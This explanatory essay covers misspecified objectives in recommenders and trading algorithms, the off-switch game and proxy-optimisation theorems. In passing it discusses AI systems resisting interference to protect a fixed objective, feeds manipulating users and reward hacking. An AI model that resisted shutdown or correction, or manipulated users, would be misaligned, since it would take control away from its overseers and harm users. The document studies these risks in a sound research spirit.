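# Human control as a remedy for wrong objectives in recommenders and trading systems

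## What does it mean to correct a wrong objective by control?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show a person, and in what order. Trading algorithms decide what to buy and sell in financial markets and place the orders. Both are optimisers, programs that choose actions to make a measured quantity, called their objective, as large as possible. The companies that own them have to write the objective in terms a computer can measure, such as clicks, minutes watched or profit, and these leave out much of what people care about. Misspecification is the gap between the written objective and what the people concerned want.

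The two broad remedies for a wrong objective are for owners to write a better one and for people to keep the power to stop and redirect the system when it goes wrong. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of what these systems compute.

### How a ranker orders a feed

The large platforms order their feeds in much the same way. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, describes the steps for posts from a user's friends, pages and groups. The system gathers every post the user could see, except those it has flagged for breaking the rules. A light, fast model narrows these to about 500, and other models predict how the user will react to each remaining post. The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score, with some adjustment for variety so that the user does not get one video after another.

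The "For You" feed on X follows the same plan. The code that X (2026) released predicts fifteen separate actions for each post, from liking and replying to muting the author, and combines them in one line:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The probabilities come from machine learning. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the prediction to the question of how similar users engaged with similar posts. But staff set the weights by hand in the Facebook formula he examines.

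The example below compares two posts, a friend's note about new opening hours at the local clinic and an acquaintance's angry claim about a politician. The weights come from a simplified formula that Brown (2026) reproduces in *Recommended Selves* from earlier work by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Clinic note | Angry claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
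| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score | | 0.36 | 0.78 |

A furious comment adds as much to the score as a grateful one. The angry claim ranks first with more than twice the score, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report from a workshop with staff of seven platforms that the core of a real ranking formula is a weighted sum like this one, but that the full version often has hundreds more terms. They also separate four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something: company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue, team goals measured over six to twelve months, the metrics used to decide after a week or two of testing whether to launch a change, and the weights in the formula itself. Engineers who keep whichever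 weights raise daily use are therefore part of the optimiser, and a fault in the company's goal will remain even if the formula is repaired.

Narayanan argues that platforms use engagement (clicks, likes, comments, watch time) because they have no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment affects their larger aims, which include revenue, contented users and sometimes civic goals. Engagement produces feedback on every post. It is a measurable proxy for what people want, and the companies know this. Meta runs over 100 prediction models for its feed, includes surveys on whether a post was "worth your time", and concedes that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value.

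The objective still leaves out a good deal. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses possible omissions: users' long-term well-being, the accuracy and diversity of what they read, and their control over it. It also covers people who never open the app, such as the residents of an obscure spot that a recommender suddenly fills with visitors. Their omission differs from the others because no amount of data on users' clicks would reveal it.

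### How a trading algorithm picks a position

The ECB's *Algorithmic trading* defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides the timing, price and size of orders and manages them afterwards, with limited or no human intervention. *Algorithmic Trading Review*, a survey that draws on work at University College London, describes a system in which one model forecasts prices, another estimates risk and a third estimates trading costs. The system uses these estimates to decide what to hold, and an execution program turns that decision into orders.

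An objective for the middle step appears in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026). In slightly simplified notation, the value of holding a position of q dollars is

V(q) = m·q − C(q) − ½·γ·σ²·q² − F(q)

Here m is the forecast return, C the cost of trading, σ the asset's volatility, γ the weight the firm gives to risk, and F the cost of funding. The risk charge grows with the square of the position, so there is a best size even when the forecast is good.

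Suppose, for illustration, that the forecast gain for tomorrow is 0.10%, trading costs are 0.02%, volatility is 2% a day, γ is 0.000002 per dollar and funding is free. A position of $1 million has an expected net gain of $800 and a risk charge of $400, so its value is $400. At $2 million, the gain and the charge are both $1,600, so the value is zero. The algorithm buys $1 million because that position has the highest value.

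The firm then has to make the purchase. Trading fast exposes it to less price movement but costs more. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) credits Almgren and Chriss with the classic treatment, published in 2000, in which the program minimises a combination of the average and variance of the cost, a second objective nested inside the first.

V(q) mostly leaves out effects on other people. The term C includes the firm's own effect on the price, since the firm pays for it, but V(q) omits the losses of everyone else who trades at the disturbed price. It also omits the chance that many firms' programs will sell at the same moment. *Algorithmic Trading Review* acknowledges that very little is known about how such systems interact. Profit less a charge for risk is close to what a trading firm wants, so the public bears most of the harm from the misspecification.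 In feeds, engagement is a looser stand-in for what the user wants, so the user bears part of the harm as well.

### A better objective, or the power to correct

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how platforms try to improve an objective. They name an outcome they care about, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to adjust the ranking. Brown's formula contains an example, a weight of −10 on the probability that a post is clickbait. If a classifier puts that probability at 5% for the angry claim and zero for the clinic note, the claim's score drops by 0.50 to 0.28, below the note's. At 4%, the claim scores 0.38 and still ranks above the note. The correction therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy, and it addresses only the fault that someone thought to name.

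People can use control to correct a wrong objective without being able to specify what is wrong with it. A user who dislikes an angry claim can hide it or switch to a chronological feed, and an engineer can reduce the weight the ranker gives to shares. But they must notice that something is wrong and have an alternative to the current ranking. The need for an alternative is a weakness of this remedy, because the alternative can also have faults. A chronological feed, for example, favors whoever posts most often.

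Control can also help with errors that have nothing to do with the objective. Suppose someone enters the volatility in the trading example as 1% instead of the true 2%. The same formula then gives a position of $4 million, whose value at the true volatility is minus $3,200. A trader could help by halting the program, but rewriting V(q) would not help because V(q) was already right.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, connected the two remedies in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that if people use a machine that they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This implies that anyone who is unsure of the purpose had better be able to interfere. It does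 not imply that being able to interfere is enough, and Wiener did not think it was.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has given the idea its best-known modern form. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he defines the problem of control as keeping absolute power over machines more powerful than their makers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later essay, condenses the argument. Most AI follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. He argues that outside the laboratory people will almost never state the objective completely and correctly, and that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will protect it, even by acting against anyone who tries to interfere. Wiener offered a choice between certainty about the purpose and the power to intervene. Russell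 thinks that certainty is out of reach and that the power to intervene will fail unless designers build the machine to accept intervention.

He proposes three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Feeds are Russell's leading example of the standard model going wrong. He argues that a system that maximises clicks will learn to manipulate its users into clicking more predictably. This goes further than his evidence. His source is a magazine article he co-wrote, and the ranker described above does not plan that far ahead, since it scores each post by the expected reaction to that post. A system that optimised over months of a user's behaviour might do what he fears. Engineers who select weights by their effect on a year's retention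 might cause some of the same manipulation, even if the program does no planning. The simpler objection, that clicks are the wrong thing to maximise, does not depend on whether the system manipulates users.

### Override, deference and objective uncertainty

People who speak of keeping machines under control often run together things that can exist separately.

An override is an act by a person or organization, such as a user hiding a post, a trader canceling orders, or an exchange halting trading. Deference is a machine's disposition to wait for a human decision or give way to it. A program that holds every order above $5 million until a trader approves it is deferential, and a programmer can write that rule in an afternoon. Objective uncertainty means that the system treats its own objective as unknown and what people do as evidence about it. Russell proposes that objective uncertainty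 will cause deference. A machine that may be wrong about what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because their attempt to stop it is evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues use a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, to work out when that reason holds.

The machine must be able to reduce its uncertainty about the objective. Suppose a ranker's designers think a share is equally likely to be worth 10 points or nothing. If the ranker can never learn more, the best it can do is treat a share as worth 5, and it behaves like any other ranker with a fixed formula. Russell makes the general point that uncertainty nothing can resolve can be replaced by an average. Uncertainty changes behaviour only when further evidence about the objective may arrive while the system is running.

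Most existing feeds do not meet this condition, even though they learn from their users all day. X's ranker, for example, predicts the chance that a user will block an author, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the result from the score. The ranker is uncertain about what the user will do, but not about how much a block should count. Because the weights are set in advance, a user's override is only another input to the same objective, and the system cannot learn from any number of blocks that its weights are wrong.

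In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed much of the mathematics, called these models first and foremost an analytical tool. He expected them to help with present-day systems, which tend to optimise shallow measures because those are available, and to make continuing human oversight part of the design. He also said that the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for truly advanced systems.

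### Who notices, who can act, who wants to

Current recommenders and conventional trading algorithms do not resist being switched off, because none of the actions available to them affect the switch. A ranker can only put posts in order, and the trading objective above has one free variable, the size of the position. X built its ranker on the architecture of a large language model, but it outputs a list of probabilities. Russell's worry applies more directly to an AI agent with a brokerage account and access to its own server, which would have more options.

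Platforms' practices support this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter began withholding its ranked feed from a test group in 2016 and continued the experiment for years. Other platforms in their workshop run similar long-term tests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan observes that platforms change their ranking weights frequently. Twitter had already revised its published weights once by the time he wrote.

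For these systems, then, the obstacles to control are human, and the first is noticing that something is wrong. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared him to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

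This difficulty arises on very different timescales in markets and feeds. A high-frequency trading program may hold a position for milliseconds, so a person watching a screen sees the error only after the trades are done. On a feed, the damage can take longer to appear than anyone spends looking for it. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. In a launch test of one or two weeks, the worse formula would probably have scored better.

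Noticing a wrong objective also does little for someone who can't change it. A user who is sick of angry posts can hide them one at a time, but the platform sets the weight on shares. It earns money from the activity those posts generate and may see no reason to change the weight. The politician in the example, who is wronged if the claim is false, may not use the platform at all.

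## How much harm does a wrong objective do, and how much can stopping or revising it recover?

The more harm an objective does when nobody intervenes, the more valuable it is to be able to stop the system or rewrite the objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model that harm and work out how much of it people can avoid by intervening, with a recommender as their running example.

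### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, ..., sₙ), one for each attribute that people care about. Their utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. But every attribute uses up something scarce, such as users' attention, so a state is feasible only if it stays within a budget, written c(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ. The designer cannot write U down in full, and so gives the optimiser a proxy P that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. The optimiser then changes the state bit by bit until P is as high as the budget allows.

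Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles at a state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits

To prove this, suppose the process settled with some omitted attribute above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free part of the budget without changing P, since P doesn't include it. The optimiser could then raise P by spending the freed budget on an attribute that P does include. So P was not yet at its maximum, and the process had not settled. Revenue and diversity only have to draw on the same budget for this to happen, and need not conflict in any deeper way.

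How much harm this does depends on the floors, the lowest levels that quantities such as well-being can reach. Suppose revenue and well-being both start at zero and count equally, and the first unit of revenue lowers well-being by one unit, the second by two, the third by four, and so on. If well-being cannot fall below −3, the optimiser raises revenue by two units and people end up one unit worse off overall. If the floor is −1,023, it raises revenue by ten units and they end up 1,013 units worse off.

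The second theorem identifies the cases in which lower floors make the loss grow without limit. The condition is that for every number u, the set of states

{s : c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which in this setting means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction arrives somewhere that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. When the condition holds, no incomplete proxy is safe: for any level of utility, however dismal, a low enough floor under an omitted attribute lets the optimiser drag utility down to that level. When it fails, at least one incomplete proxy escapes this fate. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example of such an escape. If one unit of x always buys one unit of y, and people value y twice as much as x, then an optimiser that maximises y alone does no harm, wherever the floors lie.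 Diminishing returns rule out bargains of that kind, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a suitably strong form of them guarantees compactness.

### A recommender with four attributes

Their recommender has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the plain sum, and the budget limits the sum of the squares:

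U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each further increase in one uses more of the budget. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is harder still, so the designers choose the proxy A + B.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the starting point only as a chronological or random feed with plenty of diversity and well-being. The figures below are based on the assumptions that it is (3, 3, 5, 5), every floor is zero, and A and B rise together.

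| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare budget runs out | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Trading begins to hurt | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Gains all gone | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The starting feed uses only 68 of the 100 units in the budget, so revenue and engagement quality (A and B) can at first improve without reducing diversity or well-being (C and D). From (5, 5, 5, 5) onwards, every gain in A or B reduces C or D, at a rate that keeps rising. The rate starts at one unit lost per unit gained and reaches seven by (7, 7, 1, 1). The last 1% of the proxy's growth eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being.

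Stopping the system at the peak yields a gain of 4 over the starting feed, while stopping it at (7, 7, 1, 1) yields no gain but avoids a further loss of 1.9. If nobody stops it, people end up worse off than if the designers had kept the chronological feed. The proxy rises from each row to the next, so it doesn't show when people start to lose, and an owner who values only revenue and engagement has no reason to stop at the peak.

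The prompt stop does so well here partly because diversity and well-being start at their best levels. If diversity had started at 3, a perfectly timed stop would have yielded 19.5, because A + B does not reward raising it. Stopping can preserve an attribute that the objective omits, but increasing that attribute requires changing the objective.

The example also cannot illustrate unlimited loss. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing well-being below zero would use up the budget instead of freeing it, and the optimiser would stop at zero even if the floor were lower. Whether a real recommender can do unlimited damage therefore depends on how far things like well-being can fall, which is an assumption in the model.

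### What a reviewer can recover

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let a person review the system at regular intervals. At each review the person sees everything that has happened so far and can keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the system off.

Being able to stop or revise the system guarantees no gain without some assumption about how it behaves between reviews. An optimiser could raise the proxy by increasing revenue slightly while destroying a great deal of diversity. The only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately, which yields no gain.

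They therefore assume that the optimiser is "efficient", meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only where the proxy gains from it. The person can then pick a proxy that is sure to help for a while. The trick is to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ)

or the utility that a little more of the attribute adds for each unit of budget it uses. In the recommender this works out at 1/(2sᵢ). At the start A and B have a sensitivity of 1/6, against 1/10 for C and D, so A + B is the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equal and no further improvement is possible. At (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) C and D have become the most sensitive, and a reviewer should replace A + B with C + D. The designers' original objective was a good one for that feed at that time, and it went bad because the feed changed.

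The guarantee holds only near the current state, so it limits how fast the system may move. If the state changes at a speed of at most v and reviews come every δ weeks, the system moves at most v × δ between reviews, and the current proxy must still help everywhere within that distance. Suppose A and B each rise by half a unit a week. The feed is at its best after four weeks, which is when a reviewer who comes every four weeks sees it. If engineers double the pace, the whole gain is gone by that review. They can restore the guarantee by reviewing more often or by slowing the system down. A human can't review often enough to keep up with a trading program that acts in milliseconds, so the program would have to be slowed down.

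A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, noticed that the interval between reviews matters even when every change is reversible. If a reviewer arrives when the feed is at (7, 7, 1, 1) and switches the proxy to C + D, the feed moves back through its best state. If the next review is also late, the feed continues to (1, 1, 7, 7), which is again worth 16. It can swing between these two states for as long as the reviews come late.

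Another safeguard is to make the optimiser leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Starting from (3, 3, 5, 5), it raises A and B to 5, which uses up its budget, and utility reaches 20 without a reviewer. In general, if nothing outside the proxy changes, the designer can choose a proxy so that every gain in it is also a gain in utility, but an omitted attribute that starts too low will stay too low.

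Combining the two methods removes that last flaw. At each review the person puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the optimiser holds all the others fixed. A proxy of A + C moves the ruined feed from (7, 7, 1, 1) to (5, 7, 5, 1), worth 18, and a proxy of B + D then moves it to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on the best feasible state if U is concave and c is convex, which roughly means that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more value, and uses no fewer resources, than the one before. They acknowledge that an efficient optimiser and one that leaves everything else alone are each hard to build. They also assume throughout that the system does not interfere with the reviewer.

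### Is compactness the right condition?

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is a poor account of when a proxy does harm. In one way the condition is too weak. His example has two attributes, with U = x + y, a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, floors at zero and a proxy of x alone. Compactness holds, yet an optimiser that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, finishes at about (4.25, 0), which leaves people slightly better off. This happens because y can fall by only 2 before it reaches its floor, while x rises by about 2.25. Similarly, a recommender feed that begins at (2, 2, 2, 2), worth 8, ends at 14.1 even if nobody ever checks on it. An unattended proxy leaves people worse off than before only if they were reasonably well off to begin with.

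In another way, compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If people's utility can never fall below zero, the set of affordable states worth at least zero includes every affordable state. That set extends downward without limit, so it is not compact. Neth gives an example that passes x + y through an S-shaped curve, which keeps utility between 0 and 1. People still rank the states in the same order, and the optimiser still moves from the best state to a corner, but compactness fails because utility now has a lower limit.

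He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy never produces a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse for people than today's. Under this condition, an optimiser that settles at the proxy's maximum leaves people worse off than they are today.

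These conditions also assume less about utility. Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from better to worse. This is an advantage because nobody can say how many units of well-being a feed provides.

The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance, because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Taken literally, it fails Actual Balance, because with only well-being at zero, the other three attributes can each reach 5.77, for a total of 17.3, which is higher than the starting 16. The proxy still does harm because it also drives diversity down, and with both at zero the total cannot exceed 14.1. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. It would be enough to require that every state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum values is worse than the starting state, since by the first theorem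 the optimiser ends up in such a state.

Neth also measures the damage in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is the best feasible utility minus the utility the proxy delivers, which is 5.9 in the recommender. The actual proxy loss is the status quo utility minus what the proxy delivers, which is 1.9. By the ideal loss, finding and maximising true utility is worthwhile if it costs less than 5.9. This assumes the alternative is an unsupervised proxy. If a reviewer can reliably stop the feed when utility is at 19.5, a perfect objective adds only 0.5, and a company should not spend much to get it. If the reviewer tends to step in only once utility has fallen back to 16, a perfect objective adds 4.

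El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm also depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. The distribution's tail, meaning how often very large gaps occur, determines whether pushing the measure too far is merely useless or actively harmful. This matters for feeds because a ranker picks the highest scores from a large pool. If a few posts have scores that are far too high, it will tend to pick those.

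In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more drastic conclusion about objectives that score outcomes. They prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount grows with the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before the system finds one it can bring about. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that supplying enough information remains infeasible. A program that can only put posts in order is far less capable than the systems they have in mind. But they also prove that limited optimisation of even a crude proxy can be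 better than none, which matches the rise and fall in the recommender. They leave open whether people can avert the catastrophe by continually updating the objective.

### Revising the proxy takes measurement

Neth's main objection to changing proxies is that it assumes the original problem is already solved. To choose a proxy by sensitivity, a reviewer must know the level of every attribute and how much a small increase in it would add to utility. The designers used a proxy because they could not measure these things. Holding the omitted attributes fixed has the same problem, since somebody has to be able to tell when they change.

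The objection is strong for well-being and weaker for diversity. A ranker needs a number for every post within a fraction of a second. A reviewer needs one only at each review, and can use a survey or an audit that would be far too slow and expensive for the ranker. A company can therefore check some attributes every few months that it cannot put in the objective, and revision can take account of these where a better objective could not. Neth is right about attributes that nobody can measure at any price.

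People may also be able to correct a proxy by comparing results, without measuring anything. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a repeated cycle in which a person writes a proxy, the system optimises it, people state preferences between pairs of outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the proxy to fit those preferences. In benchmark environments known for producing faulty optimisation, the method did substantially better than learning an objective from preferences alone. The method depends on people being able to see which outcome is better, which is easier with two short simulated runs than with two versions of a feed whose effects take a year to appear.

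### Knowing when to stop

Neth ends up with a weaker rule, which he calls chilling optimisation. People build the best proxy they can and let the system maximise it. They need to know whether things are getting better or worse, but not how good they are. When things get worse, they stop the system, look for a better proxy and start again. The rule prevents a long decline, but it does not guarantee the best state, or even an improvement on the status quo, because a bad proxy can do harm from the start.

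In the four-attribute feed, a slightly slow reviewer can still keep most of the gain. Suppose A and B again rise by half a unit a week, and the reviewer notices nothing until utility is half a point below its peak. That happens in week six, and stopping then still secures 3.5 of the possible gain of 4. If no one stops the system, the rest of the gain disappears over the next two weeks. If the proxy keeps rising at the same rate, the final loss of 1.9 takes about a day.

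The reviewer therefore has to detect the decline while it is still shallow, and the attributes that are declining are the ones nobody measures. Could people work out the stopping point beforehand instead? Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that they cannot, at least without a mathematical description of how the proxy differs from the goal, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation set on principle. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show what such a description could buy. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, and in 19.3% of the experiments true reward peaked and then fell as the agent pursued the proxy harder. Their remedy treats each objective as an arrow and asks the designer for an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the truth. Training stops when

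proxy gained per unit of distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

In the tests, with a correct θ, the rule prevented the fall every time. It was also very cautious, and lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

The rule works well for the recommender. The angle between A + B and A + B + C + D is 45 degrees, and at that angle the system stops exactly at (5, 5, 5, 5). But a designer who is too confident in the proxy and sets the angle at 10 degrees lets the system continue to about (7, 7, 1.2, 1.2), which is worth 16.4. The distance moved includes any movement in diversity and well-being, so the designer still has to know how far those have shifted, though no longer what they are worth.

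The effects of a wrong objective are harder to detect when they take time to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months each. On social media, a change to the ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up exponentially, a two-week test measures less than a third of it.

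The participants were not very worried by this. They agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals are more interesting to read about. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is good evidence that short tests predict the business results platforms care about, but much weaker evidence about utility in Neth's sense, because use can rise in both the short and the long run while well-being falls.

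The exceptions also pose a problem for his rule. Sigerson and colleagues do find reversals in some areas, including changes to content quality, which are often attempts to repair the objective. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. Anyone who treated a fall in watch time as a sign of harm, and stopped at the first bad reading, would have cancelled the repair.

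A reviewer who correctly sees that things are getting worse still has to find out why. In the model, the optimiser causes every change, but in the real world, as Neth points out, a natural disaster or a hostile actor may be to blame, and the system may be doing good. Platforms can find the cause more easily than most institutions because they can run randomised experiments, in which outside events affect the test group and everyone else alike. This comparison works for harms that stay with the user who sees the feed. But if a feed makes a whole town angrier, the users who kept the old ranking live there too, so comparing the groups will understate the harm or miss it.

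## When does uncertainty about its objective make a machine defer to people?

A system that stops and asks in time is more useful than a person who reviews its actions late. A fixed rule for when to ask, such as holding large orders for approval, covers only the cases the programmer thought of. Russell hopes that uncertainty about its objective will give a machine a reason to ask in other cases too. Whether it does depends mainly on how likely the machine is to be wrong by its own estimate and how often the person's answer is wrong.

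### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a person and a machine have the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Later work calls such games assistance games. Both players receive

R(s, h, r; θ)

where s is the state of the world, h and r are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the human wants. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does.

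Because the machine and the person share a payoff, the machine gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equal to 0.49. She makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that concludes she prefers staples then makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the machine can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

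People seem to teach in this way without instruction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal by assuming that she acts as if the machine were not there. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants chose ingredients for a recipe that a robot had to guess. They succeeded more often with a robot that treated their choices as teaching than with one that used the older method. Many said they had behaved much the same with both, and one had chosen ingredients that ruled out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. Someone who avoids opening a video so that her feed will not fill with similar ones is also teaching, although an engagement ranker has no way to detect it.

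### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this to a single decision. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U and the machine does not. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the machine off. The expected values are

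- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- defer: E[max(U, 0)]

The third line assumes that the person is rational, so that she approves when U is positive and refuses when it is negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as zero. Its average therefore cannot be smaller than either of the alternatives:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Its advantage over acting is the expected harm the person prevents, which is the probability that U is negative times the average loss when U is negative.

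Russell illustrates this with Rob, a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the hotel's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking because it avoids a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

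The argument depends on Alice's choice carrying information about U. If only a random power cut could stop Rob, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch in place. *The Off-Switch Game* also counts both going ahead without asking and disabling the switch as "acting", but a trading program that places an order without approval has not disabled its kill switch (the function that halts it and cancels its open orders). Present feeds and trading systems have no means of disabling their switches, so for them failing to defer means going ahead without asking.

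### How thin the margin can be

The result holds however confident the machine is, but the advantage of asking shrinks as its confidence grows. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which Rob is more confident, with an estimate spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. The difference is only 0.5 because Alice would refuse one time in ten, and the average loss she would avoid is 5.

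Suppose that her answer is wrong with probability ε, whichever way it should have gone. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for the less confident Rob gives a limit of about 31%.

| Rob's estimate of U | Value of acting | Value of asking | Error rate at which asking stops paying | Cost of waiting at which asking stops paying |
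|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% | 0.5 |

A fixed loss from asking, such as the time Alice spends reading the message, has the same effect. If this loss exceeds 0.5, the confident Rob books without asking, even if Alice never makes a mistake.

In trading, much of the cost of asking is delay. Suppose that a program puts the value of an order to the firm, in thousands of dollars, somewhere between −10 and 90. The negative values represent reasons for refusing that the objective omits, such as a promise to a client. Suppose also that the order loses $1,000 of its value each second as other traders find the same opportunity. If a trader takes d seconds to reply, and approves only if the remaining value is positive, asking is worth

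(90 − d)² ÷ 200

thousand dollars. An immediate answer makes this $40,500, but after little more than half a second it drops below the $40,000 that the program expects from trading at once. After ten seconds it is $32,000. If the estimate ranged from −40 to 60 instead, the program could afford to wait about 15 seconds. An opportunity that lasts for milliseconds is gone before the trader has seen the question.

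The firm could have the program ask the trader about a rule before the market opens, instead of asking about each order. One answer might cover thousands of trades without delaying any of them. But the trader would be judging the typical order and could miss one that breaks the promise to the client.

Designers could give the machine a stronger reason to defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In a version of the off-switch game where the machine receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthens its reason to wait but reduces that value. The loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from, which is a concern for a ranker ordering 500 posts.

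### Treating the written objective as evidence

The right amount of uncertainty has to come from somewhere. In Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, it comes from the objective that the designer wrote and the situations the designer had in mind. The machine treats the written objective as a clue to the intended one. It assumes that

P(written weights | intended weights) ∝ exp(β × V)

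where V is the value, by the intended weights, of the behaviour that the written weights would produce in the designer's test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then turns this into a probability for each possible set of intended weights.

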